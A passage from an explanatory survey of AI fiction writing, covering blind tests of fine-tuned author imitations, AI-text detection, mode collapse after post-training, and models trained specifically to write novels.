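With both groups of readers combined, AI won most of the quality choices for 28 of the 30 authors and most of the style choices for 29. AI's share of the quality choices ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. Its share of the style choices ranged from 18% for Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. Tulathimutte's result is surprising given the experts' praise, but general readers made 63 of the 72 choices for each author, so these figures mostly reflect their judgment. Each author's result also comes from a single AI excerpt, which is too little evidence to conclude that Tulathimutte is hard to imitate and Gay easy.

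The amount of training text made no visible difference. Tulathimutte's two books came to 0.89 million tokens and Orhan Pamuk's works to 10.9 million, but across the 30 authors, the amount of text explained less than 2% of the variation in either quality or style. A writer who has published little may therefore be as easy to imitate as one with a long career, although a test with one excerpt per author would miss a small advantage from having more text.

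### Detection and clichés

Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, which is one excerpt in a small sample of 30. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither detector flagged any human excerpt at the threshold the researchers used.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that experts preferred the fine-tuned output because fine-tuning removed the habits that make AI prose recognizable. In the prompted comparisons, their statistical model predicts that experts would choose an excerpt with a Pangram score of 0.1 about 69% of the time and one with a score of 0.9 about 31% of the time. After fine-tuning, this penalty for high scores disappeared. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Pangram scored almost all human excerpts near 0 and almost all prompted AI excerpts near 1, so the penalty largely restates the experts'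 preference for human text. After fine-tuning, nearly every excerpt on both sides scored near 0, so the prediction for high-scoring text rests on very few examples and has an interval of 37% to 89%.

The researchers also measured clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and only phrases that both accepted counted. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. In the prompted excerpts, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between a high detection score and rejection by experts. After fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3%, which is not statistically different from zero. Three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter of the link in the prompted excerpts, so most of the experts' dislike of detectable text had other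 causes, perhaps the overexplaining and strained metaphors that they often mentioned.

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models, given a simple request, now recognise AI prose about as well as Pangram 4.1. Claude Fable 5.2 can often name the company whose model wrote a text, or the person who wrote it, though it does worse with less-known authors. A detector that can recognise individual authors' styles might detect the flaws in an imitation, or it might attribute the text to the imitated author, which would be a worse mistake than the older detectors made.

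### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, published in January 2026, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when models were only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures do not independently confirm the other paper's results, because the two papers share the same 28 writers, 50 authors, 240 pairs of excerpts and ethics approval, and their agreement scores match to two decimal places. The January paper also used the 131 general readers from the first version of the other paper.

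The percentages differ because the January paper counts majority verdicts instead of individual choices, which makes a modest preference in either direction look stronger. Experts chose the human excerpt over the prompted one 73% of the time. If three readers each independently have a 73% chance of choosing the human excerpt, at least two of them will choose it about 82% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 58% preference for fine-tuned text becomes a majority for AI in about 62% of pairs.

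For the January paper, Chakrabarty also interviewed 21 of the writers for about an hour each, a few weeks after the judging. Each had received ten pairs in which a reader had preferred AI to the writer's own excerpt, and five in which the writer had preferred AI to another writer's work. One described being "pretty horrified". A writer who admires Roxane Gay, and had been confident of imitating her well, began to doubt their own grasp of language. Another went back to their own work to look for something a machine could not mimic. One who edits school essays, and considered themselves good at spotting AI, found that the excerpts read like the work of a competent writer who was sometimes funny and understood irony.

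Some writers explained the result in ways that did less damage to their confidence. One suspected that they had looked mainly for readability and so picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Another had treated the assignment as paid work under time pressure, although the researchers had set no deadline. The interviews were also likely to cause alarm, because the writers received only pairs that AI had won, including some from the prompted comparisons, which AI mostly lost. A writer who had seen the complete results might have been less shaken.

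### What the writers and models did not have to do

A 100,000-word novel is as long as more than 220 excerpts of the maximum length, and it also needs consistent characters and a plot that develops. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* states that its results do not extend to long texts, and that models of the time could not write a coherent long work without help. It defends the short format on the grounds that a writer must sustain voice and style in every passage of a longer work. That is reasonable for judging sentences, but many novels fail because of problems that readers cannot see on any single page.

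The writers and the models also did not invent their scenes. The content summaries came from published passages, so an acclaimed author had already decided who was in the scene, what happened and in what order. In the Han Kang example, the excerpts all describe a woman who gives birth alone in early winter, sterilises a pair of scissors and begs the baby to live. Much of the scene's power comes from those choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that choosing words, syntax and narrative framing is itself creative work, and the large differences between excerpts with the same content support this. The experiment therefore tests how well writers and models execute a scene, not whether a model could have thought of it.

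Imitation is an unusual task for a novelist, and the January paper concedes that the MFA writers may not have been very good at it. Fine-tuned models are trained to do it. The humans and the prompted models had 20 sample passages, while the fine-tuned models learned from an average of 583 times as many tokens, including the rest of the book the scene came from. Human writers who had never read that book were at a disadvantage, though being able to choose which author to imitate probably reduced it. The fine-tuned models did not simply copy, since for most authors, phrases from the author's own books made up less than 6% of the words in the AI excerpt. The highest figure was about 10%, for Ishiguro.

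The fine-tuned excerpts also had some editing, while the human writers had no editor. The researchers regenerated any excerpt that left out part of the content or repeated the original word for word, then had ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies. The experts' 58% therefore applies to a fine-tuned model with an automatic copy-editor. This matters little for the commercial question, because a publisher could run the same corrections for almost nothing.

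The published experiment always compared AI imitations of acclaimed authors with imitations by MFA writers, not with the authors' own work. The researchers left out the originals because readers might have recognised them or found them online. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, which introduces a conversation with the novelist Vauhini Vara about her New Yorker essay on this research, however, describes graduate students who preferred AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez to the writers themselves, or could not tell them apart.

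### The cost comparison

Costs ranged from $25 to $276 per author, with a median of $81 for fine-tuning and 100,000 words of text. Chakrabarty and colleagues compare this with $25,000 for a human writer and calculate a saving of 99.7%. The $25,000 is equivalent to $75 per 300 words, so it appears to be the experiment's fee scaled up to the length of a novel, not what a publisher typically pays for a first novel. Nearly all of the AI cost is for training, and another 100,000 words in the same style would add about $3.

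The researchers acknowledge that the $81 covers only raw text. Somebody still has to plan the book, write a summary for each passage, choose among drafts and join them together. If this took an editor 300 hours at $40 an hour, the total would be about $12,000, and the saving would fall from 99.7% to just over half. The hours are invented, but the example shows that the cost of an AI novel depends almost entirely on human labour, which the experiment did not measure. Very short texts need much less of that labour, so the 99.7% is more realistic for them.

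Chakrabarty and colleagues argue from these results that fine-tuning a model on one author's books in order to imitate that author should not count as fair use. American courts deciding fair use consider, among other things, whether the unlicensed use harms the market for the original work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case that 13 authors brought over the training of Meta's models, Judge Vince Chhabria accepted that a flood of AI books could cause such harm. He expected it to hurt newcomers more than famous authors, whose readers want those authors in particular. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree, because readers liked imitations of the kind of author whose distinctive voice should offer protection.

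Their results support part of this argument by showing that a fine-tuned model can cheaply produce short passages in a famous author's style that readers like. But no reader paid for anything or chose between an imitation and the author's next book. The readers also did not know that AI had written half the texts, and Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would still prefer the AI texts if they knew. The researchers add that a low enough price might attract buyers even without that preference. Judge Chhabria's expectation about famous authors concerns what people buy, so only sales data could refute it.

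### Later comparisons

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz from March 2026 as independent support. The journalists Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson asked readers to choose between human and AI passages, and 54% of the more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI text. The selection of passages may have favoured AI. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI model picked the human passages and then wrote its own version of each, and that not all of the human passages were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistics and graphics, adds that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now. Because so many readers judged only five pairs of passages, the quiz gives a precise result for those pairs but much less evidence about AI writing in general.

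Earlier research agrees more with the experts, who rejected prompted text, than with the general readers, who approved of it. In a 2024 study, professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. Model stories passed three to ten times fewer of the tests than stories by successful authors, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). The 2024 study used even older models. *Fabula* (2026), which describes a writing tool developed with professional writers, repeats the familiar complaints about clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings, but says newer models seem to write better.

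Most recent blind tests leave out experts. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories on 11 aspects of creativity and found little difference in quality. The only significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration, where the AI stories scored higher. A model rating the same stories favoured the AI ones far more strongly than people did. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used amateur writers and raters, and says its findings may not apply to professional work. It also cites earlier research in which stories by experts were rated more creative than AI stories.

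Comparisons that use newer models tend to leave out human writers. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scores opening chapters by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on seven measures from narrative theory, but compares them only with another model's chapters. The professionals who judge writing for Surge AI's ranking also choose between models. There seems to be no published test in which expert readers compare trained writers with the leading models of late 2026, whether prompted or fine-tuned.

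Such a test would be inexpensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon have published the writing prompts, and at the original rate of $75 for ten quality comparisons, three experts could each judge 150 new pairs for a total of $3,375. A prompted model would have to beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 43%.

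## Why model prose sounds alike

A chatbot tends to answer the same request in much the same way each time, and chatbots from different companies often give similar answers. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a model returning a few typical answers when many different good ones exist. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause is post-training, which improves the typical answer but narrows the range of answers. Researchers still disagree about how much of the sameness was already present in base models.

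### The habits of chatbot prose

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists several of these habits in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, including constant contrast, em dashes and groups of three. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, another of Gwern's essays, adds clear morals and punchlines to the list.

| Habit | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Denying one thing to assert another | "It wasn't silence. It was a held breath." |
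| Groups of three | "She packed her books, her letters and her regrets." |
| A dash before the surprise | "He opened the box — and found it empty." |
| An ending that states the lesson | "Some doors, he realised, only open when you stop knocking." |

Human writers use all four devices. They become tiresome when they turn up on every page, whatever the subject.

Models also reuse names and plots. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three responses to a request for a story that begins "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man called Liam wonders why she left. Each story is competent, and a reader who saw only one would notice nothing wrong.

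Sameness therefore has to be measured at several levels. A single text can be predictable from line to line, one model's texts can resemble each other, and so can texts by different people who write with AI.

### Predictability within a text

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested whether published fiction is harder to predict than model fiction. The human stories came from *The New Yorker* (2010 to 2019) and Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. Sui went through each story sentence by sentence, giving a model the text so far and comparing the sentence it wrote next with the author's own. The test covered 28 models, counting base and post-trained versions separately.

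One measure was surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens and is the quantity that pretraining loss averages. Human sentences scored two to four times as high as the models' own, but that figure is badly inflated because each model scored its own sentences, and a model gives high probabilities to text it has just generated. When Sui had a separate model score sentences from four post-trained models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising.

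Another measure, pointwise mutual information, held up better. It compares the probability of each token given the story so far with its probability when the sentence stands alone. With the separate scorer, the median was 1.31 for *New Yorker* authors and between 1.73 and 1.93 for the models, in natural logarithms. This means that the preceding story multiplied the probability of a typical token by about 3.7 in the human sentences and by 5.6 to 6.9 in the models' sentences. The models mostly continued what was already in the story and introduced unexpected material less often than the human writers did.

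Sui dropped *New Yorker* stories longer than 4,096 tokens, and the published sentence counts imply that only about 70 of the 504 stories remained. The test also covers one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect a predictable plot. Unpredictable prose is also not necessarily better. Sui compared surprisal with scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences and found average correlations of about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for model text, too weak to predict the quality of a given passage.

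### Similarity between texts and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. Their main results cover 25 models. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, and identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

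Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarity scores from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases in their descriptions of iPhone cases. A writer who switches chatbots to find something new may therefore get the same idea.

The models do repeat themselves, but much of a high similarity score comes from answering the same question. Two answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a length and a tone, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs with different ideas in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, such as one answer that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and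 between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

Counting ideas avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two visible groups, one around a river and a smaller one around a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of the answers and a weaver in 14%, and some answers made several comparisons. In 2,150 answers from Jiang and colleagues' data, the shares were 90% and 3%. The correction removes the second group, but the river still dominates. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared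 it to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might cluster there too.

The 15 models ranged from GPT-4o to early 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier study. The two studies used different requests, and the average mixes older and newer models, so it could hide a modest improvement. Still, the figure should have fallen if newer models had largely solved the problem. This supports critics who say that default chatbot prose has changed little, though it does not measure the quality of that prose.

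Human answers are hard to obtain for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online for answers in a small pilot, suspected that language models had written most of them, and discarded the results. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes human answers and reports an average similarity of 0.857 within a model and 0.657 between people. But those figures compare repeated answers from one model with answers from about three different people, and a person who answered the same question many times would repeat things too. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and most pairs of models were still more alike than the people were. Basque was the only language in which the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

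Readers may also find stories less alike than embeddings suggest. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of outputs for the same topic from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar. With plain requests, poems averaged 1.90 and jokes 1.83, but stories averaged 2.74, which is closer to "somewhat dissimilar" than to "somewhat similar".

### Prediction or post-training

One possible explanation is that models learn to predict what usually comes next. This leads to typical prose only if the system favours the most probable tokens, as it does at a low temperature, or if the model has learned common patterns better than rare ones. A model that predicted perfectly, and picked each token at random according to its probabilities, would produce rare phrases as often as they occur in its training text.

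Imperfect learning of rare patterns is a plausible cause, and Sui's results offer some support for it. Base models have had no post-training, yet human sentences scored more than twice as surprising as the models' own. However, each model's own probabilities produced these scores. Similar self-scored figures shrank considerably under a separate scorer, and Sui's check with that scorer did not include base models.

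The rival explanation is that post-training removes variety that the base model had. Gwern argues that a chatbot's prose sets only a lower bound on what the underlying model can do, because developers train it to be inoffensive and may instruct it not to imitate living authors. If the prose is merely dull despite this, Gwern concludes, the underlying model must be much better. Gwern cites fiction samples from GPT-3 in June 2020 that still read well, although GPT-4 is far better at programming. Gwern also thinks ChatGPT's difficulty with unrhymed poems more likely came from post-training, raters' tastes and the way the software splits words into tokens. Some researchers had taken the difficulty for an inherent weakness of language models.

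The lower-bound argument is sound as far as it goes, because dull output doesn't prove that a model can't write better. But the argument doesn't prove that a base model writes well. Someone still has to elicit the good prose, and hand-picked published samples show a model near its best. The fine-tuned GPT-4o is stronger evidence, since expert readers slightly preferred its prose to that of trained writers after firmly rejecting the same model's prompted prose. However, it had also been trained on each author's complete works, so its improvement may not reflect only what the model could already do.

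Direct comparisons mostly support the post-training explanation. West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that base models did better than their post-trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing and rock-paper-scissors. When asked for random numbers, the post-trained models chose 7 too often.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked the loss of diversity through the stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish each stage of training. The study generated 16 stories for each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The estimate was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the two finished assistants. In one of the assistants, the variety of words rose sharply while the content of the stories became more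 alike, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the loss.

A model judge also rated the assistants' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Such judges are weak on style, but it is believable that the assistants' stories were better, because a base model often fails to follow the request. Another set of Olmo models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without example responses or preference data. They kept nearly all of the variety in stories, but the judge rated their stories above the base model's only about half the time, so keeping the base model's variety does not make the writing good.

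Much of the narrowing happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, another openly documented family, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example responses, and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the total loss came from training on examples. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* had reported something similar for early OpenAI models, where a version trained on examples gave less varied output than one trained with a reward model.

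A model's variety seems to depend more on which examples it learns from than on whether it learns from examples at all. Karouzos and colleagues found that an Olmo model lost 62% of its variety, averaged over 15 tasks, when it learned from the output of two other models. A sister model that went on to train on a broader mix had lost only 38% by the end of that stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that training on examples can narrow or widen a model's range, depending on the model and the data.

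The two explanations are becoming harder to separate. *Generative AI mode collapse*, also by Gwern, notes that ChatGPT's output is now all over the web and that developers use it to train competing models. A new base model may therefore pick up chatbot habits by predicting its training text accurately.

### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

Preference training adds its own narrowing, and Zhang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of it. They propose that raters have a typicality bias: of two equally good answers, they tend to prefer the more familiar one. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, the reward is then

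r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is the probability that the base model gave it, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full version has a noise term, which makes no difference to the result.)

Post-training looks for new probabilities π that make the average reward as high as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The number β sets the size of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

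π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Putting the biased reward into this solution turns the logarithm into a power:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving the base model's probability raised to the power γ. γ is above 1 whenever raters prefer familiar text, even slightly.

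Suppose a base model has three equally good openings for a story, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The rarest opening falls from one story in five to one in twenty, even though raters did not consider it worse than the others.

The effect compounds over a longer text. If a story involves ten independent choices of this kind, the base model takes the most typical option all ten times in about one story out of 1,000. The sharpened model does so in one out of 12.

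In this simplified case, a user could cancel the power by raising the temperature to 3, but this would also weaken the preference for good answers over bad ones by the same factor. Jiang and colleagues note that, in practice, high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, checking whether the more probable answer got a higher score for helpfulness. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. These values cannot be used directly in the formula, because the researchers measured probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality. If the less probable one is clumsy, a rater who marks it down is not showing a bias, so the true α may be lower.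 Collecting more ratings would not remove a real bias, because the raters share it.

The lost variety seems to be at least partly recoverable. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, poems from the Tulu model after preference training scored about 30% for variety instead of 10.8%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found this technique no better than asking for all possible answers, but that still suggests the model can produce varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues got a more limited result by rewording their requests for metaphors. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

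*Generative AI mode collapse* argues that companies have had little reason to fix the narrowing of model prose, because the training that causes it also makes each default answer more polished. Customers see the polish in their first conversation but can see the narrowing only across many answers.

### Writing with AI and collective variety

Experiments suggest that some of the sameness in model output remains in work people write with a chatbot's help, even though they don't have to accept its prose. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that help from AI can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that essays became less varied in content when people wrote them with InstructGPT, an early post-trained model. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar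 result for people who used ChatGPT to brainstorm.

Stories can get better while becoming less varied. If two writers each take one of the three openings above from the model, they get the same one 38% of the time with the base probabilities and 64% of the time with the sharpened ones. Each may have a better opening than they would have found alone. Neither writer can see the overlap, but an editor who reads 200 submissions would quickly notice it.

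Chatbot style may also spread to people who are not using a chatbot. Gwern describes assuming that someone had pasted in ChatGPT's output, then being told that they had written the text themselves and had learned to write from ChatGPT. This evidence is anecdotal, but if such cases are common, the gap between human and model prose could shrink without any improvement in the models.

### Which limits look permanent

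Some critics think no change in training will make models original, because models have not lived. Sun made a version of this argument, mainly about nonfiction. It is harder to defend for fiction, because many novelists write well about wars they never fought by drawing on letters, memoirs and other novels, and a model can learn from all of these too. Fine-tuned models also beat trained writers overall without having lived, although human authors had invented the scenes. Experience supplies details that nobody has yet written down, and a model can use them only if somebody tells it, so not having lived limits what a model can discover more than how well it can write.

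Reporting seems harder for AI to take over, since a chatbot cannot knock on a door or sit through a trial. But parts of the job, such as interviewing by message, do not require physical presence. Gwern writes in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) that models can now plan interviews by considering possible replies and choosing interesting questions. It is still unclear whether a frightened source would confide in a machine, or who would be responsible for its mistakes.

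A third argument is that good writing has no single right answer to reward, whereas a mathematical proof can pass or fail. Rewarding the average of people's opinions can favor safe writing. Suppose ten readers all give one poem 7 out of 10, while another gets 10 from four of them and 4 from the other six. The first poem averages 7 and the second 6.4, so a model trained on averages learns to write poems like the first, even though four of the ten readers much preferred the second. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each item and found that reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well on answers that divided the raters, even when the overall quality was similar.

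This problem comes from averaging, which developers could avoid. They could train a model on one editor's taste, or score a whole set of stories for variety as well as quality. Gwern argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that the main obstacle is motivation, because poets and novelists are a small market and programming pays better. Gwern's example is Suno, whose software generates songs. Its lyrics were monotonous rhymes until the company decided that this was a problem and fine-tuned a better model. By 2025, Gwern found that models could produce good creative work, but a person still had to pick it out from the rest.

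## Models trained specifically to write well

In March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had trained a model for creative writing. He posted a story it had written when asked for metafiction about AI and grief, meaning a story that comments on its own making. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing*, this was the first time AI writing had "really struck" him, but he did not know when or how OpenAI would release the model. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* describes the story as divisive, and a writer for PC Gamer called it "purple prose". One story picked by OpenAI's chief executive is weak evidence of how well or badly the model writes. The request also suited an AI, because a metafictional narrator can talk about being artificial. Smaller groups have since tried to train models for prose, and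 some have published their methods.

### A model trained on 6,000 novels

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* argues that assistant training teaches habits that harm fiction. An assistant should tell the truth, answer directly and clear up ambiguity, but a novelist needs characters who lie and questions that stay open for hundreds of pages. The paper therefore starts from a base model, Mistral's Ministral 3, which has 14 billion parameters and is much smaller than the leading assistants.

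The developers took their training text from about 6,000 public-domain novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Software summarised each novel at several levels, from individual scenes up to the premise, and listed about 35 features of its style, such as tense, diction and the handling of dialogue. It also made up a request that a user might have typed to get that book, sometimes with spelling mistakes. Each training example follows the order a writer would need, starting with the request, continuing with increasingly detailed plans and ending with the novelist's own text. Plans make up 39% of the tokens.

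The model learned by ordinary next-token prediction. Every token after the request counted toward the training loss, so the model learned to plan and to write prose at the same time. The developers kept training until it had adapted so strongly to the format that it put most of its probability on a few continuations.

To write a book, the model first produces a short preview and an overall plan covering the plot, the characters and the rules of the fictional world. It writes the first chapter straight away, so a user can abandon a poor start before paying for the rest. It then plans each later chapter scene by scene before writing it.

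The model may still have some assistant habits. After training only on novels and their plans, it still solved about half the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The developers suspect that the supposedly raw base model had already been trained on instruction-like data.

### How it beat GPT-5.5

The developers prepared 360 requests, two thirds for original fiction and one third for fan fiction, and compared the first chapters the models wrote. No human readers judged the chapters. The developers consider language models unreliable judges of fiction, so they used one, Gemma 4 31B, only to extract details such as a character's goals and the questions left open. Fixed rules then decided whether the chapter passed each of seven tests. For example, a chapter passes the test for a continuing goal only if a character has a goal in the first four paragraphs and acts on it somewhere in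 paragraphs 5 to 12, and the evidence covers at least three paragraphs.

The table gives the percentage of chapters that passed. The last row is a plain average of the seven tests.

| Test | Book model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The premise soon causes trouble | 34 | 23 | 19 | 37 | 44 | 28 |
| A character keeps pursuing a goal | 31 | 38 | 19 | 44 | 43 | 36 |
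| An obstacle makes a character react | 74 | 51 | 25 | 64 | 47 | 30 |
| A mystery is left open | 32 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Readers can follow the opening | 80 | 87 | 79 | 84 | 94 | 91 |
| The point of view is under control | 89 | 92 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 93 |
| Exposition comes when needed | 16 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 51 | 43 | 34 | 48 | 49 | 42 |

The book model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. Two of its wins over GPT-5.5 were by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 360 requests. The mystery test best supports the developers' argument. All five assistants usually failed it, apparently because they answer questions that a first chapter should leave open. The book model passed twice as often as the best of them.

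The headline claim is less impressive alongside the other columns. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 are also general-purpose models, yet both average within about three points of the book model, and DeepSeek is 15 points ahead of GPT-5.5. So assistant training in general cannot explain why GPT-5.5 did so badly. With all six models included, the book model leads on three tests, which is still a good result for a model of its size.

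Despite the paper's title, the results include no chapters by human authors, so it is unclear how often published novels would pass the exposition test. A good novel with a leisurely opening could fail several tests. Most of the tests cover no more than the first twelve paragraphs, and they measure structure, so a chapter full of clichés could pass all seven.

### Keeping a whole book consistent

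The book model cannot yet write whole books reliably. The developers scored how closely each stage followed the one before, on a seven-point scale converted to percentages. For original fiction, the preview scored 94% for following the request, the plan scored 54% for following the preview, and the first chapter scored 39% for following the plan. Part of the last drop may be harmless, since a first chapter can't carry out the plan for a whole book. But later chapters also drifted from their own plans, with scores falling from 73% for the first chapter to 51% for the last one measured, and as low as 37% for some in between. If a text ran long enough, the model began to repeat itself and never recovered.

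About half of the model's attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, went to material outside the current chapter, including its plans. The model seems to access the right information without always applying it.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and gives it a structured record of the characters, past events and things that still have to happen. Such a record should stop a character who breaks a leg in chapter 3 from running in chapter 4, and a promise stays in it until somebody keeps or breaks it. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither consistency nor writing quality fell noticeably as the target length grew from 10,000 to 100,000 words. The record can prevent contradictions, but the quality of each page still depends on the model.

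*DeepWriter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among several AI agents to produce books of more than 100,000 words with citations and images. The system scored 80.92 out of 100 on BookScore, a measure the researchers devised.

Readers' reactions to complete books would be better evidence. *AutoFiction*, a research platform, hosts 41 AI-written books and collects reviews, comments on single paragraphs, and reading times. Early readers found some descriptions and concepts interesting but also reported frequent faults. Reading time may prove the most useful measure, because it can show where readers give up on a book, which tests of opening paragraphs can't.

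### Less predictable prose

Some developers see sameness as the problem with AI prose. One new lab blames it on training, and in August 2026 a reviewer for the newsletter Every tried the lab's writing model. The reviewer found its writing less predictable "but not necessarily any better" (*I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing*, 2026). This is one reviewer's opinion, but the mathematics of variety makes it plausible.

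Researchers often measure variety as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them. For the three equally good story openings in the earlier example, preference training left probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, which give an entropy of 0.64. Making the three equally likely raises it to 1.10, the maximum for three answers. If two of the openings were nonsense, equal probabilities would still give 1.10, because the formula uses only the probabilities.

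Springboards launched Flint, a tool for marketers and other creative workers, in April 2026. Springboards (2026) says training gave Flint higher entropy at the points in a text that lead to substantively different answers. Targeting those points is sensible because an unusual plot turn can improve a story, while an unusual preposition is usually a mistake. A marketer choosing from 20 slogans can also tolerate 15 bad ones, but a novel reader can't tolerate so much bad writing.

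The book model's training, by contrast, lowered entropy, but the model still left more mysteries open than any of the assistants. What a model learns from may matter more than how evenly it spreads its probabilities.

Writing can also vary in more than one way. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026) found that different models' writing is similar in meaning but differs in form, and that similarity scores based on embeddings hide the differences in form. A developer who rewarded a model for distance between embeddings might therefore get stories on new subjects written in similar sentences.

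Training away specific habits is easier. Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, used a laptop and 161 example answers to train a small model to avoid em dashes, groups of three and similar habits. On 40 new requests, a weighted count of these habits fell from 121 to 12.5 per 1,000 words, compared with a usual score of under 15 for human writing. An earlier version had scored lower, at 9.9, but it wrote opinion pieces without opinions, invented studies and joined every sentence to the next with "which". Kannike fixed these problems with a filter that checks whether an answer does what was requested, but still describes the released model's voice as "plain to the point of flat".

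Something similar may have happened at much larger companies. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), written for Graphite, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and shows well-known AI habits as a whole 29% less often than human writers. But the model writes about what things are *not* 12 times as often as people do. Claude's score for mannered prose has risen 19% since Opus 4. Default prose is changing, but a decline in familiar AI habits is poor evidence that it is getting better.

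### Rewards from editors and expert readers

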